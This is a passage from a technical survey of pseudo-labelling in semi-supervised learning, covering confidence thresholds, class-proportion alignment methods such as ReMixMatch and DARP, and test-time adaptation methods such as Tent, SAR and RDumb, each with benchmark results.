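| SVHN, 25 | 2.08 | 4.95 | 4.14 | 2.09 |

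Adapting the threshold helps most when labels are scarce, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly matters with 100 labels per class. On SVHN with 25 labels per class, FreeMatch's error was about twice FixMatch's, and FlexMatch's was more than twice FixMatch's. Some digits are much rarer than others in SVHN, so a low count of confident predictions for a digit doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned it badly. Lowering the threshold for that digit may let in wrong pseudo-labels.

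### Replacing raw confidence

All these rules still rank predictions by the network's own confidence. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) objects that this filters pseudo-labels by how certain the network is, regardless of whether they are correct. Its remedy is to train the network to be better calibrated. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, instead learn a new score whose only purpose is to pick pseudo-labels. They look for the score and thresholds that accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the share of wrong ones below a chosen tolerance ε. Their procedure alternates with ordinary training:

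1. Hold the classifier fixed and train a small network to score its predictions, using the outputs of the classifier's last two layers and some held-out labelled images. The loss rewards accepting more predictions and penalizes accepting wrong ones.
2. On a second held-out labelled set, find the lowest threshold for each class at which the share of wrong predictions, e, satisfies e + 0.25√(e(1−e)) ≤ ε. If there are too few images per class, use one threshold for all classes.
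3. Accept pseudo-labels with the new scores and thresholds, and continue training the classifier.

The square-root term is a safety margin. With their usual tolerance of 5%, the measured share of wrong predictions can be at most about 1.7%.

In the version they submitted for review, Vishwakarma and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | SVHN, 250 labels |
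|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 90.80 | 59.09 | 97.57 |
| FixMatch with calibration training | 90.41 | 54.16 | 97.55 |
| FixMatch with learned scores | 92.69 | 69.10 | 96.54 |
| FreeMatch | 92.26 | 63.13 | 92.90 |
| FreeMatch with learned scores | 93.10 | 68.76 | 96.65 |

The gain of ten points on CIFAR-100 is large, and calibration training, the remedy from *Do not trust what you trust*, did not help on that dataset. But the training runs were short. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained their own method for 25,000 steps and gave the other methods more steps to equalize computing time (37,000 on CIFAR-10). Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch for about a million steps and reached 94.93% with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, above every figure in the table's CIFAR-10 column. The learned scores clearly speed up training, but the table doesn't show that they improve the final result.

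Making pseudo-labels harder to revise can lower accuracy. FixMatch normally discards each pseudo-label after one step. When Vishwakarma and colleagues instead reused the old pseudo-label for any image that no longer passed the threshold, FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 67.62%. With learned scores, reusing old pseudo-labels changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, presumably because fewer of them were wrong.

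They also varied the tolerance during training. Lowering it from 40% to 1% in five stages gave an accuracy of 91.11% on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 1% to 40% gave 35.38%, with very large differences between runs. Each run ended right after its last stage, so the network with the rising tolerance had no time to recover from the worst pseudo-labels. This may explain why the results seem to contradict the usual advice to be strictest at the start.

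Liu and colleagues look at how a prediction distributes the probability left over from its top class. If one rival class holds most of it, the network may be confusing two classes. Their measure of unreliability, for K classes and a top probability of p, is

−ln p + (K−1)² v / (2(1−p))

where v is the variance of the other classes' probabilities. Suppose one photograph gets 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and another gets 80% "cat" with the remaining 20% spread evenly over nine other classes. A threshold favours the first photograph, and so does entropy, at 0.325 against 0.940. But the new measure gives 0.505 for the first and 0.223 for the second, so it favours the second.

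Their method, CoVar, plots the two parts of the measure for every prediction in a batch, splits the predictions into a reliable and an unreliable group, and weights them accordingly. To test whether the second part adds information, they trained image-segmentation networks on different groups of pseudo-labels. They scored the networks by the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Pseudo-labels used | Score |
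|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.95 and reliable by the new measure | 78.9 |
| All with a confidence of at least 0.95 | 77.2 |
| All that are reliable by the new measure | 79.8 |
| Both of the groups above combined | 78.5 |

Dropping the confident but suspect predictions raised the score by 1.7 points, and adding the less confident but reliable ones raised it by another 0.9. This is direct evidence that a threshold of 0.95 keeps some harmful pseudo-labels and excludes some useful ones.

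The evidence from classification is weaker. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, CoVar's error was 4.81%, compared with 5.89% for the method it builds on and 4.90% for FreeMatch. In a test with 100 labels per class, Liu and colleagues reported errors of 4.75% for CoVar and 8.75% for a fixed threshold of 0.95. But the same paper reports a 5.02% error for FixMatch, which uses that threshold, so the fixed-threshold version in this test was unusually weak.

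### The labels that tuning needs

Learning a score takes labels too. On CIFAR-10, Vishwakarma and colleagues trained the classifier on 250 labels but used 1,000 more to learn the scores and another 1,000 to set the thresholds. On CIFAR-100, they used 6,000 extra labels alongside 2,500 for training. They did not test FixMatch with those extra labels in its training set, where they might help considerably. In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, FixMatch's CIFAR-100 error fell from 28.29% with 2,500 labels to 22.60% with 10,000. In their conference slides, Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on validation data can be a bottleneck in practice.

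Ordinary tuning has the same problem. *SemiScope* (2026), a method for security data, uses an optimizer to search for the threshold between 0.5 and 0.99. Researchers usually score the candidates in such a search on a validation set. In benchmark experiments, this set often has more labels than the training set, as it did for the grid of loss weights.

Oliver and colleagues calculated how many validation labels a reliable comparison needs. For n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that

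P(|measured error − true error| < d) > 1 − 2exp(−2nd²)

In the worst case, n must be about 18,400 to measure the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For an error near 13%, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.9 points with 5,000 labels and 6.6 points with 100. A hundred labels would be enough to find the corner of the grid where the error is very high, but not to reliably distinguish an error of 12.88% from one of 17.62%.

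Trying many settings makes a small validation set more misleading. Suppose someone tests 1,000 settings, each on a different set of 100 images, and every setting has a true error of 13%. The lowest measured error will probably be 3% or 4%. In practice all the settings share one validation set, so their measured errors tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this effect.

Different methods' errors may rise and fall together across validation sets, so Oliver and colleagues checked whether accounting for this would allow a reliable comparison. For networks trained on SVHN with 1,000 labels, they measured each method's error relative to the Pi-model's on the same small validation sets. With 100 validation labels, a tenth of the number used for training, the differences between methods were still smaller than the noise. They concluded that methods that need heavy tuning may be of limited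 practical use.

Weight decay matters alongside the loss weight and the threshold. Sohn and colleagues found that with few labels, setting the weight decay ten times too high or too low could lower accuracy by ten points or more, a far larger drop than any threshold they tried caused.

This kind of tuning is impossible without any labels. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy would not replace it, because wrong predictions can also have low entropy. The remaining option is to reuse settings from a labeled dataset, as Arazo and colleagues did with their weights, but they had labels to check that the reused weights worked.

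## Correcting pseudo-labels with expected class proportions

People who can't label many images may still know roughly how common each class is, which is enough to notice when a network puts too many images in one class. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022), Wang, Wu and colleagues found that this happens even when all classes are equally common. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and averaged its predictions over the unlabelled images. Some classes got far more than their one-tenth share of the probability, especially early in training, and the imbalance persisted.

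Even before any training on pseudo-labels, CLIP's predictions are lopsided too. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures in each of its thousand classes, but CLIP assigned more than 3,500 to one class.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance in pseudo-labels to classes that look alike. FixMatch often mistook ships for planes, and the classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to closely resemble other classes. These mistakes change the class totals when they run mainly in one direction. Suppose a network is given 1,000 ships and 1,000 planes, and labels 300 ships as planes but only 100 planes as ships. It then trains on 1,200 "planes" and 800 "ships", which tends to raise the "plane" logit on ambiguous pictures and cause the network to label more ships as planes.

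A higher confidence threshold made the imbalance worse. When Wang and colleagues kept only CLIP predictions with at least 0.95 confidence, more than 60 of the thousand classes had none left. FixMatch reached 55.7% accuracy with these predictions as labels, below CLIP's own 59.6%.

### The alignment rule

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, correct the totals with a rule they call distribution alignment. For each class k, with q as the network's prediction for one image:

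aligned q(k) = q(k) × p(k)/p̃(k), rescaled so that the classes add up to one

Here p(k) is the expected share of class k, which ReMixMatch estimates from the labelled images, and p̃(k) is the network's average prediction for that class over the last 128 batches of unlabelled images. ReMixMatch sharpens the result and uses it as the pseudo-label.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for one photograph | 0.60 | 0.40 |
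| Running average | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expected proportions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected divided by average | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Prediction times that ratio | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| Aligned pseudo-label | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The correction changes the label from "cat" to "dog". Suppose the network's predictions reflect the visual evidence correctly but are based on shares of 80% cats and 20% dogs. By Bayes' theorem, dividing the predicted probabilities by these shares gives the relative support for each class from the visual evidence. The results are 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for "cat" and 0.40/0.20 = 2 for "dog", a ratio of 2.67 to 1 in favour of "dog". If the classes are actually balanced, 73% of the photographs with this prediction show dogs, and changing their labels to "dog" reduces the error from 73% to 27%.

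If 80% of the photographs really show cats, the original prediction needed no correction. Of the photographs with this prediction, 60% show cats, so flipping their labels raises the error from 40% to 60%. The prediction and the running average are the same in both cases, so only the expected proportions can determine whether to flip the labels.

Alignment has little effect on confident mistakes. With the same averages, a "cat" prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.96, which would still pass FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. Alignment therefore works best early in training, while the network is still unsure.

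### Confident predictions with a varied average

Berthelot and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Bridle, Heading and MacKay, who proposed maximizing the mutual information between a classifier's inputs and its outputs. Mutual information measures how much the prediction depends on the image, and it works out as

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

The first term rewards the network for using all the classes across the dataset, and the second is ordinary entropy minimization. A network that gives every image the same prediction scores zero because the two terms are then equal, whether that prediction is 100% "cat" or 10% for each of ten classes. With ten classes, a network reaches the maximum score of 2.303 if it is certain about each image and uses all the classes equally, even if it labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

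This objective favours equal class proportions even when the true proportions are unequal. If 80% of the images show cats and 20% show dogs, a perfect classifier scores 0.500. Relabelling three eighths of the cats as dogs makes the totals equal and raises the score to 0.693. Alignment can use any expected proportions. It also changes the targets rather than adding a loss term, so it needs no weight of its own, unlike the class-balance term in Arazo and colleagues' grid.

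Alignment counteracts collapse in a different way. If the network gives every image the same prediction, the running average settles at that prediction and cancels it, so the target becomes the expected class proportions. With ten balanced classes, every pseudo-label assigns 10% to each class, even if the network gave "cat" 99%. Training on these targets pulls the network away from "cat".

This protection has limits. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, ReMixMatch still needed an extra task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, to prevent collapse. With 250 labels, removing alignment raised the error from 5.94% to 7.28%, while removing strong augmentation raised it to 12.51%. Alignment still kept the average prediction closer to the true proportions throughout training.

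Wang and colleagues got a larger gain with fewer labels. Their method subtracts λ log p̃(k) from each logit before choosing the pseudo-label. With λ = 1, this would match alignment to equal proportions. They used λ = 0.5, which turns the 60/40 prediction above into 43/57. The correction always favours classes that the network predicts less often, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the class proportions.

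With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, this correction raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%. Changing the training loss as well, so that rarely predicted classes needed higher logits, raised it to 94.6%. With 250 labels, the full method improved accuracy only from 94.9% to 95.4%.

### When some classes are rare

Researchers make unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 by discarding images, often until the most common class has 100 times as many as the rarest. Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, trained FixMatch on such a set with a tenth of the images labelled. The network recognised 98.5% of the test images in the most common class and 8.4% in the rarest. But when it predicted one of the two rarest classes, it was right about 98% of the time.

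CReST uses these rare but reliable predictions. After each round of training, it adds pseudo-labelled images to the labelled set. It keeps every image that the network assigns to the rarest class, but only the most confident 22% of those assigned to the most common class. A variant, CReST+, also aligns the predictions with a smoothed version of the labelled class proportions. To smooth them, it raises each proportion to a power t and rescales, so with t = 0.5 an 80/20 split becomes 67/33. The power falls from 1 to 0.5 over the rounds, because strong smoothing at the start puts too many wrong images in the rare classes.

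For the same number of training steps, FixMatch's accuracy was 67.3% without correction, 69.7% with ordinary alignment and 73.6% with alignment to the smoothed proportions. CReST reached 74.8% and CReST+ 78.1%.

These figures come from a balanced test set, so a method can raise its average by gaining more accuracy on rare classes than it loses on common ones. In one run that Wei and colleagues report class by class, CReST+ raised average accuracy from FixMatch's 64.9% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the rarest class rose from 7.2% to 70.8%, while accuracy on the most common fell from 98.7% to 93.8%. If the test images had the same class proportions as the training images, these per-class accuracies would give FixMatch 92.0% overall and CReST+ 90.5%. The correction is worthwhile if rare classes matter as much as common ones, as they might in medical diagnosis, but not if the aim is to make the fewest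 mistakes.

### When the unlabelled proportions are different

ReMixMatch and CReST take their expected proportions from the labelled images, which may not represent the unlabelled ones. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, estimate the unlabelled proportions from the network's typical mistakes. Suppose held-out labels show that a network calls 90% of cats and 30% of dogs "cat", and it calls 60% of the unlabelled photographs "cat". If c is the true share of cats, then

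0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.6

so c is 0.5. The estimate assumes that the network makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets. It can also be rough, because Kim and colleagues held out only ten labelled images per class. If the network had recognised eight of the ten cats instead of nine, the estimate would be 0.6.

Their method, DARP, also matches the expected totals exactly, which ReMixMatch's rule doesn't. For example, two photographs might have "cat" probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95, which average 0.80, when the expected share is 0.50. ReMixMatch's rule changes them to 0.32 and 0.83, which average 0.57. DARP finds the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the average exactly 0.50. It weights each prediction by one over its entropy, so confident predictions move less. In this example, it gives 0.11 and 0.89.

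Kim and colleagues tested the effect of wrong proportions. Their labelled CIFAR-10 images had a 100-to-1 imbalance, while the unlabelled images were either balanced or had the opposite imbalance, so that the class with the fewest labelled images had the most unlabelled ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on balanced test images.

| Method | Unlabelled images balanced | Unlabelled images reversed |
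|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| ReMixMatch with the labelled proportions | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| ReMixMatch with estimated proportions | 85.0 | 75.3 |
| ReMixMatch with DARP and estimated proportions | 89.7 | 80.1 |

With the wrong class proportions, ReMixMatch did about ten points worse than a network trained without the unlabelled images. Estimating the proportions added 26 to 37 points, compared with 5 points from matching them exactly.

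In *AdaMatch*, Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021) address a similar problem that arises when the labelled and unlabelled pictures differ in style, for example clip art and photographs. They align the unlabelled predictions to the network's average prediction on the labelled pictures. They don't use the true label proportions because a network with low accuracy may be unable to match them. Over six pairs of styles with 345 kinds of object, removing alignment lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 17.7%, a larger drop than from removing either of the method's other two additions. They warn that the approximation gets worse as the class proportions of the two sets become more different.

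### Doing without an estimate

*Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the unlabelled proportions. Its method, CPG, moves an unlabelled image into the labelled set only if the model predicts the same class with high confidence for both a weakly and a strongly altered copy. CPG then counts the classes in the enlarged set and adjusts the training loss so that common classes have no advantage. These counts are always available, but wrong pseudo-labels can distort them.

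CPG has trouble finding reliable pseudo-labels when there are very few labels. In *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared CPG with their newer method, SAGE, and several others, including SimPro, on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. SimPro estimates the class proportions of the unlabelled data by counting confident pseudo-labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on unlabelled sets of the same size. In the last two columns, the most common class has 150 times as many images as the rarest.

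| Method | Equal classes | Steadily rarer classes | Arbitrary proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 58.79 | 45.25 | 48.36 |
| FreeMatch | 69.94 | 46.85 | 45.38 |
| SimPro | 15.86 | 16.71 | 15.89 |
| CPG | 62.16 | 49.05 | 50.24 |
| SAGE | 76.96 | 59.26 | 61.24 |

FreeMatch's objective favours balanced classes. FreeMatch beat FixMatch by 11 points when classes were balanced, but this advantage mostly disappeared or reversed under imbalance. The averages cover three runs, and FreeMatch's results with balanced classes varied by about 10 points. On CIFAR-100, FreeMatch trailed FixMatch even with balanced classes, so the balance assumption can't explain every difference between them. SimPro performed close to chance in all three columns, which suggests that 40 labels were too few for it to start learning.

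SAGE uses similarities between images instead of class proportions. It links unlabelled images with similar features, follows chains of these links, and trains the network to give linked images similar features. It also gives less weight to less confident pseudo-labels, as SoftMatch does, and to those that score only slightly above the second choice. Like Debiased Self-Training, it does not use pseudo-labels to train the head that produces them.

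Hou and colleagues added these parts one at a time, testing each version on equal and unequal classes. Average accuracy rose from 45.56% to 49.58% with the separate head, to 55.01% with the weights and to 57.89% with the links between images. Most of SAGE's gain therefore came from general protection against bad pseudo-labels, although the order of the additions may have affected each part's share.

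The methods differ in the outside knowledge they need:

| Method | Source of the expected proportions | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| ReMixMatch | Labelled images, or prior knowledge | The unlabelled images have these proportions |
| Wang and colleagues' correction | None, but it favours less-predicted classes | Those classes are under-predicted, or matter more than their numbers suggest |
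| CReST | Labelled images | Both sets have similar proportions |
| DARP | Labelled images, or an estimate from typical mistakes | Both sets have similar proportions, or the network makes similar mistakes on both |
| AdaMatch | Average prediction on labelled images, or prior knowledge | The unlabelled proportions are similar |
| CPG | Counts of labels and accepted pseudo-labels | Most accepted pseudo-labels are right |
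| SAGE | None | Images with similar features usually belong to the same class |

All seven also assume that every unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. If the unlabelled images include strangers' faces, as in Oliver and colleagues' example, alignment still divides them among the people the network is meant to recognise. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that methods for unbalanced classes, including CReST and DARP, perform worse when the unlabelled data contain unknown classes.

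## Adapting an image classifier at test time with no labels

A network trained on clear photographs may later have to classify ones taken in fog or through a dirty lens. Its users often have no labels for the new images, and the original training data may be private or too large to ship with the network. Test-time adaptation continues to train the network on the images it has to classify. In the strictest version, the trained network is the only source of information about an image's class.

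Adapting at test time with no labels removes the labelled loss that limited entropy minimization. In the earlier calculation for a cluster of images with a shared logit, one label could correct a mistake if the entropy weight was below about 3.6. Without a label, only updates made for other images can correct the mistake.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used entropy as the only loss and, for stability, adjusted less than 1% of the network's parameters. These parameters belong to the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Each layer has many channels, and for a channel value x it computes

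x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 during training, and fog shrinks all its values to a quarter. A value of 3 becomes 0.75. With the old μ and σ, the normalized value drops from 1 to −1.25. With the foggy images' own mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.25, it is 1 again.

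Tent repeats the following steps for as long as images arrive:

1. Take a batch of images (64 for ImageNet) and compute μ and σ for each channel from that batch.
2. Predict the classes and give these predictions as the answers.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions and its gradient for every γ and β.
4. Change γ and β by one gradient step, which takes effect from the next batch.

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. The table gives error rates in per cent, at the highest severity for CIFAR and averaged over five levels of severity for ImageNet.

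| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 | – |
| New μ and σ only | 17.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| Pseudo-labels above a tuned threshold | 15.7 | 41.2 | – |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |

Recomputing μ and σ, which involves no training, accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points gained on CIFAR-10. Entropy minimization adds the other 3 points there and about 6 on ImageNet.

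The restriction to γ and β was essential. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted network, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then made the network worse. Tent also depends on the network's initial predictions being reasonably accurate. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Even on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22, so a large fall in entropy was weak evidence of a large improvement.

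### Small batches, mixed corruptions and ordered classes

Tent's tests used shuffled images with one kind of corruption at a time. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested three harder conditions separately: images supplied one at a time, all 15 corruptions mixed together, and images presented class by class. The table gives percentage accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet images, where random guessing scores 0.1%. SAR is Niu, Wu and colleagues' own method.

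| Network | Method | One at a time | Mixed corruptions | Classes in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | Tent | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | None | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| | SAR | 34.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | Tent | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
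| | SAR | 56.3 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

Part of the problem is batch normalization, which computes μ and σ over the batch. A single image gives poor estimates of them, a batch that mixes foggy and noisy images gives averages that suit neither, and a batch of dogs gives values specific to dogs. Group and layer normalization compute μ and σ within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them.

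Entropy minimization could still fail without batch normalization. On images with severe noise, the ResNet with group normalization gradually came to assign every image to the same class. The gradients grew suddenly as this collapse began, then shrank almost to zero, as the entropy gradient does when predictions are nearly certain.

SAR adds three safeguards. It trains only on images whose predictions have entropy below 0.4 × ln 1000 (about 2.76). It computes each gradient after shifting the weights slightly in the direction that most increases entropy, which favours weights that still work well after a few bad updates. If a running average of the entropy falls very low, SAR restores the original γ and β.

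The entropy filter is fairly loose. It rejects a prediction of 50% for one class with the rest spread evenly over the other 999, but it accepts an even split between 15 classes, which has an entropy of ln 15, or 2.71. When the test images were sorted by class, the filter raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%. Adding the shifted gradients raised it to 54.5%, and adding the resets raised it to 58.2%. The gain from resets came entirely from two corruptions, snow and frost, where accuracy had fallen to around 20%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties on the network's internal features, which can also collapse.

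### Long streams and resets

Changing conditions can cancel Tent's gains. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Tent raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.5% to 40.0% when it adapted to each corruption separately, but accuracy was only 31.2% when the corruptions came one after another.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built much longer tests to see where such declines end. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. Every image has two corruptions, one of which slowly fades over the stream while the other grows stronger. The researchers balanced the two so that an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy would stay at about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty level. The table gives average accuracy over whole streams, in per cent.

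| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the harm from entropy minimization alone. Tent uses the same new μ and σ and adds only the entropy updates, which lowered accuracy on the medium streams from 27.9% to 1.4%.

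CoTTA learns from a slowly changing teacher model and resets a random 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step, but its accuracy still fell below that of the unadapted network. ETA minimizes entropy only on images whose predictions are confident and differ from its recent average prediction. It had looked stable on the shorter benchmark, where its accuracy was 43.8%. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.

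RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, which comes to about 117 resets per stream. A reset loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions reserved for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 125 steps gave 42.1% accuracy on those corruptions, because the network spent most of its time adapting again after resets. Intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps gave between 46.0% and 46.7%.

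EATA's penalty was harder to set. A weak penalty gave higher accuracy than the standard one on the reserved corruptions (47.1% against 44.0%) but lower accuracy on the hard streams (3.8% against 8.7%), so tuning on a short test with labels led to the worse setting for a long run. With a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and doubling the penalty lowered accuracy to 16.5%. RDumb scored 50.2% with the same model and streams.

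The decline isn't universal. Tent did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images, so success on a small benchmark is weak evidence of success on a task with a thousand classes.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy with two clouds of points and a classifier that could adjust only two scales. Suppose the classes lie at −1 and +1 along one axis, and a corruption adds noise with a typical size of 5 along another. With equal weights on the two axes, the noise contributes about five times as much to the logits as the class does. Putting more weight on the noise therefore makes predictions more confident, even though the noise carries no information about the class. In their simulation with strong noise, the classifier reached high accuracy, then kept changing until both entropy and accuracy were low. With weaker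 noise, it reached high accuracy and stayed there.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) looked for the corresponding change in real networks. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. Using the network's internal features for 16 broad classes, they measured how tightly the images formed clusters and how far those clusters lay from the average features of each class in uncorrupted images.

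The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. During the rise, tighter clusters went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the clusters stayed close to the ordinary class averages. During the fall, the clusters drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell most where they drifted furthest (a correlation of −0.79). Tent doesn't change the final layer, which turns features into classes. That layer still assigns classes based on roughly where they were in training, so a tight cluster in the wrong place gets the wrong label. The correlations fit this account but don't prove that the drift causes the errors.

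Another experiment suggests that Tent's gains don't depend entirely on confident, correct predictions guiding the others. Running Tent after removing the 45% of images that the network initially classified correctly still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 with the full set. Accuracy rose by 7.88 points even after removing every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses. This is probably because a corruption distorts many images in a similar way, so an adjustment that tightens the clusters can undo some of the distortion even when the current labels are wrong. Wrong pseudo-labels can therefore produce useful updates for a while if the network starts with well-organized features.

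### Knowing when to stop

Filtering, freezing most of the parameters, resetting and stopping early can all run without labels for the incoming images, but someone has to choose the entropy limit, which parameters to update and the number of steps. Stopping early suits a single, lasting corruption. In a changing stream, it would leave the network adapted to past conditions, so periodic resets are more useful there. The number of steps before accuracy peaks also varies with the data, and the training loss doesn't show when the peak occurs because entropy can keep falling afterwards.

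Other measurements have their own drawbacks as warning signs:

| Measurement | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Very low average entropy | Appears once the network has collapsed |
| Growing weights | Noticeable only well after accuracy has fallen |
| Tightness of clusters | Increases during both the rise and the fall |
| Distance from ordinary class averages | Requires labelled images from the original task |
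| Changed predictions | Requires labelled datasets to convert into accuracy |

The last of these comes from *The Entropy Enigma*. Its method adapts the network for 1,000 steps and counts how many of 1,000 images change class, giving more weight to predictions that were confident at first. A formula fitted to labelled datasets turns the weighted count x into an estimate of the original network's accuracy:

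accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

A count of 100 gives an estimate of 47%, and a count of 200 gives 26%. Over 23 collections of images, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average and by 21.6 points in the worst case. The estimate can warn a user that the starting network is unreliable on the new images, but it doesn't show at which step adaptation starts to do harm.

Resetting at fixed intervals has drawbacks too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and argues that no single interval is likely to suit every case. It also found that accuracy declined over long runs on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, which include drawings and other styles of image, so the problem isn't limited to artificial corruptions.

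Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the network only when its predictions become concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the logits, convert the result to probabilities p, and compute

concentration = Σ pₖ log pₖ

Concentration is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction, so it rises towards 0 as one class comes to dominate. The method triggers a reset when concentration exceeds its running average, which starts high to give the network time to adapt. The reset restores the layers nearest the output first, and restores more layers the further concentration is above the average. The method also pulls parameters that mattered for earlier images back towards their past values. On one hard stream, concentration was closely correlated with accuracy, with an absolute correlation of 0.88.

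They added these resets to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the streams from *RDumb*.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

On the hard streams, the best method still misclassified nearly four in five images, and several methods published between 2022 and 2025 did worse than no adaptation. EATA was one of them. Its accuracy was 0.8% in this comparison but 8.7% in the 2023 one, so results also depend heavily on how researchers implement a method.

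Concentrated predictions can also be correct, for example when a batch contains mostly dogs. Lim and colleagues accept that nobody can tell the two cases apart without labels. The running average allows for a lasting imbalance, and in one test, extra resets on healthy networks improved accuracy, so false alarms may do little harm. The exact measurement matters more, since accuracy on the hard streams fell to 0.69% when they averaged the probabilities instead of the logits. They had chosen their settings on a small reserved part of a hard stream, presumably with its labels. A user facing an unfamiliar kind of image would have no such data to check whether the same settings work.

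## When a confident student corrects its teacher's mistakes

Self-training can also remove mistakes. If most of the teacher's labels in a group of similar images are correct, a student that has to treat similar images alike can fit the labels best by predicting the correct label for the mislabeled images too. Whether the student is more accurate than its teacher therefore depends on how many mistakes the teacher makes and how they are spread across these groups.

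### Correct neighbours

Suppose a teacher labels each photograph in two clusters of 100 dog photographs as "dog" or "cat". The student must give every photograph in a cluster the same class, so it fits the teacher's labels best by choosing the more common label in each cluster.

| Correct labels | Labels contradicted by "dog" | Labels contradicted by "cat" | Student's choice | Student's accuracy |
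|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | Dog | 100% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | Cat | 0% |

In the first cluster the student corrects 20 mistakes, and in the second it adds 40. Over both clusters, 60% of the teacher's labels are right but only 50% of the student's answers are. With more classes, 40 correct labels could be enough for the student to get the second cluster right. If 30 of the wrong labels were "cat" and 30 were "fox", "dog" would still be the most common label.

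Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a more general result. They count two images as neighbours if small alterations can turn both into the same image. Let a be the largest share of wrong labels in any class. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The share a is below one third.
2. Any set of images that makes up at most a share a of its class has neighbours that make up at least C times as much of the class, or all of it, where C is above 3. This property is called expansion.
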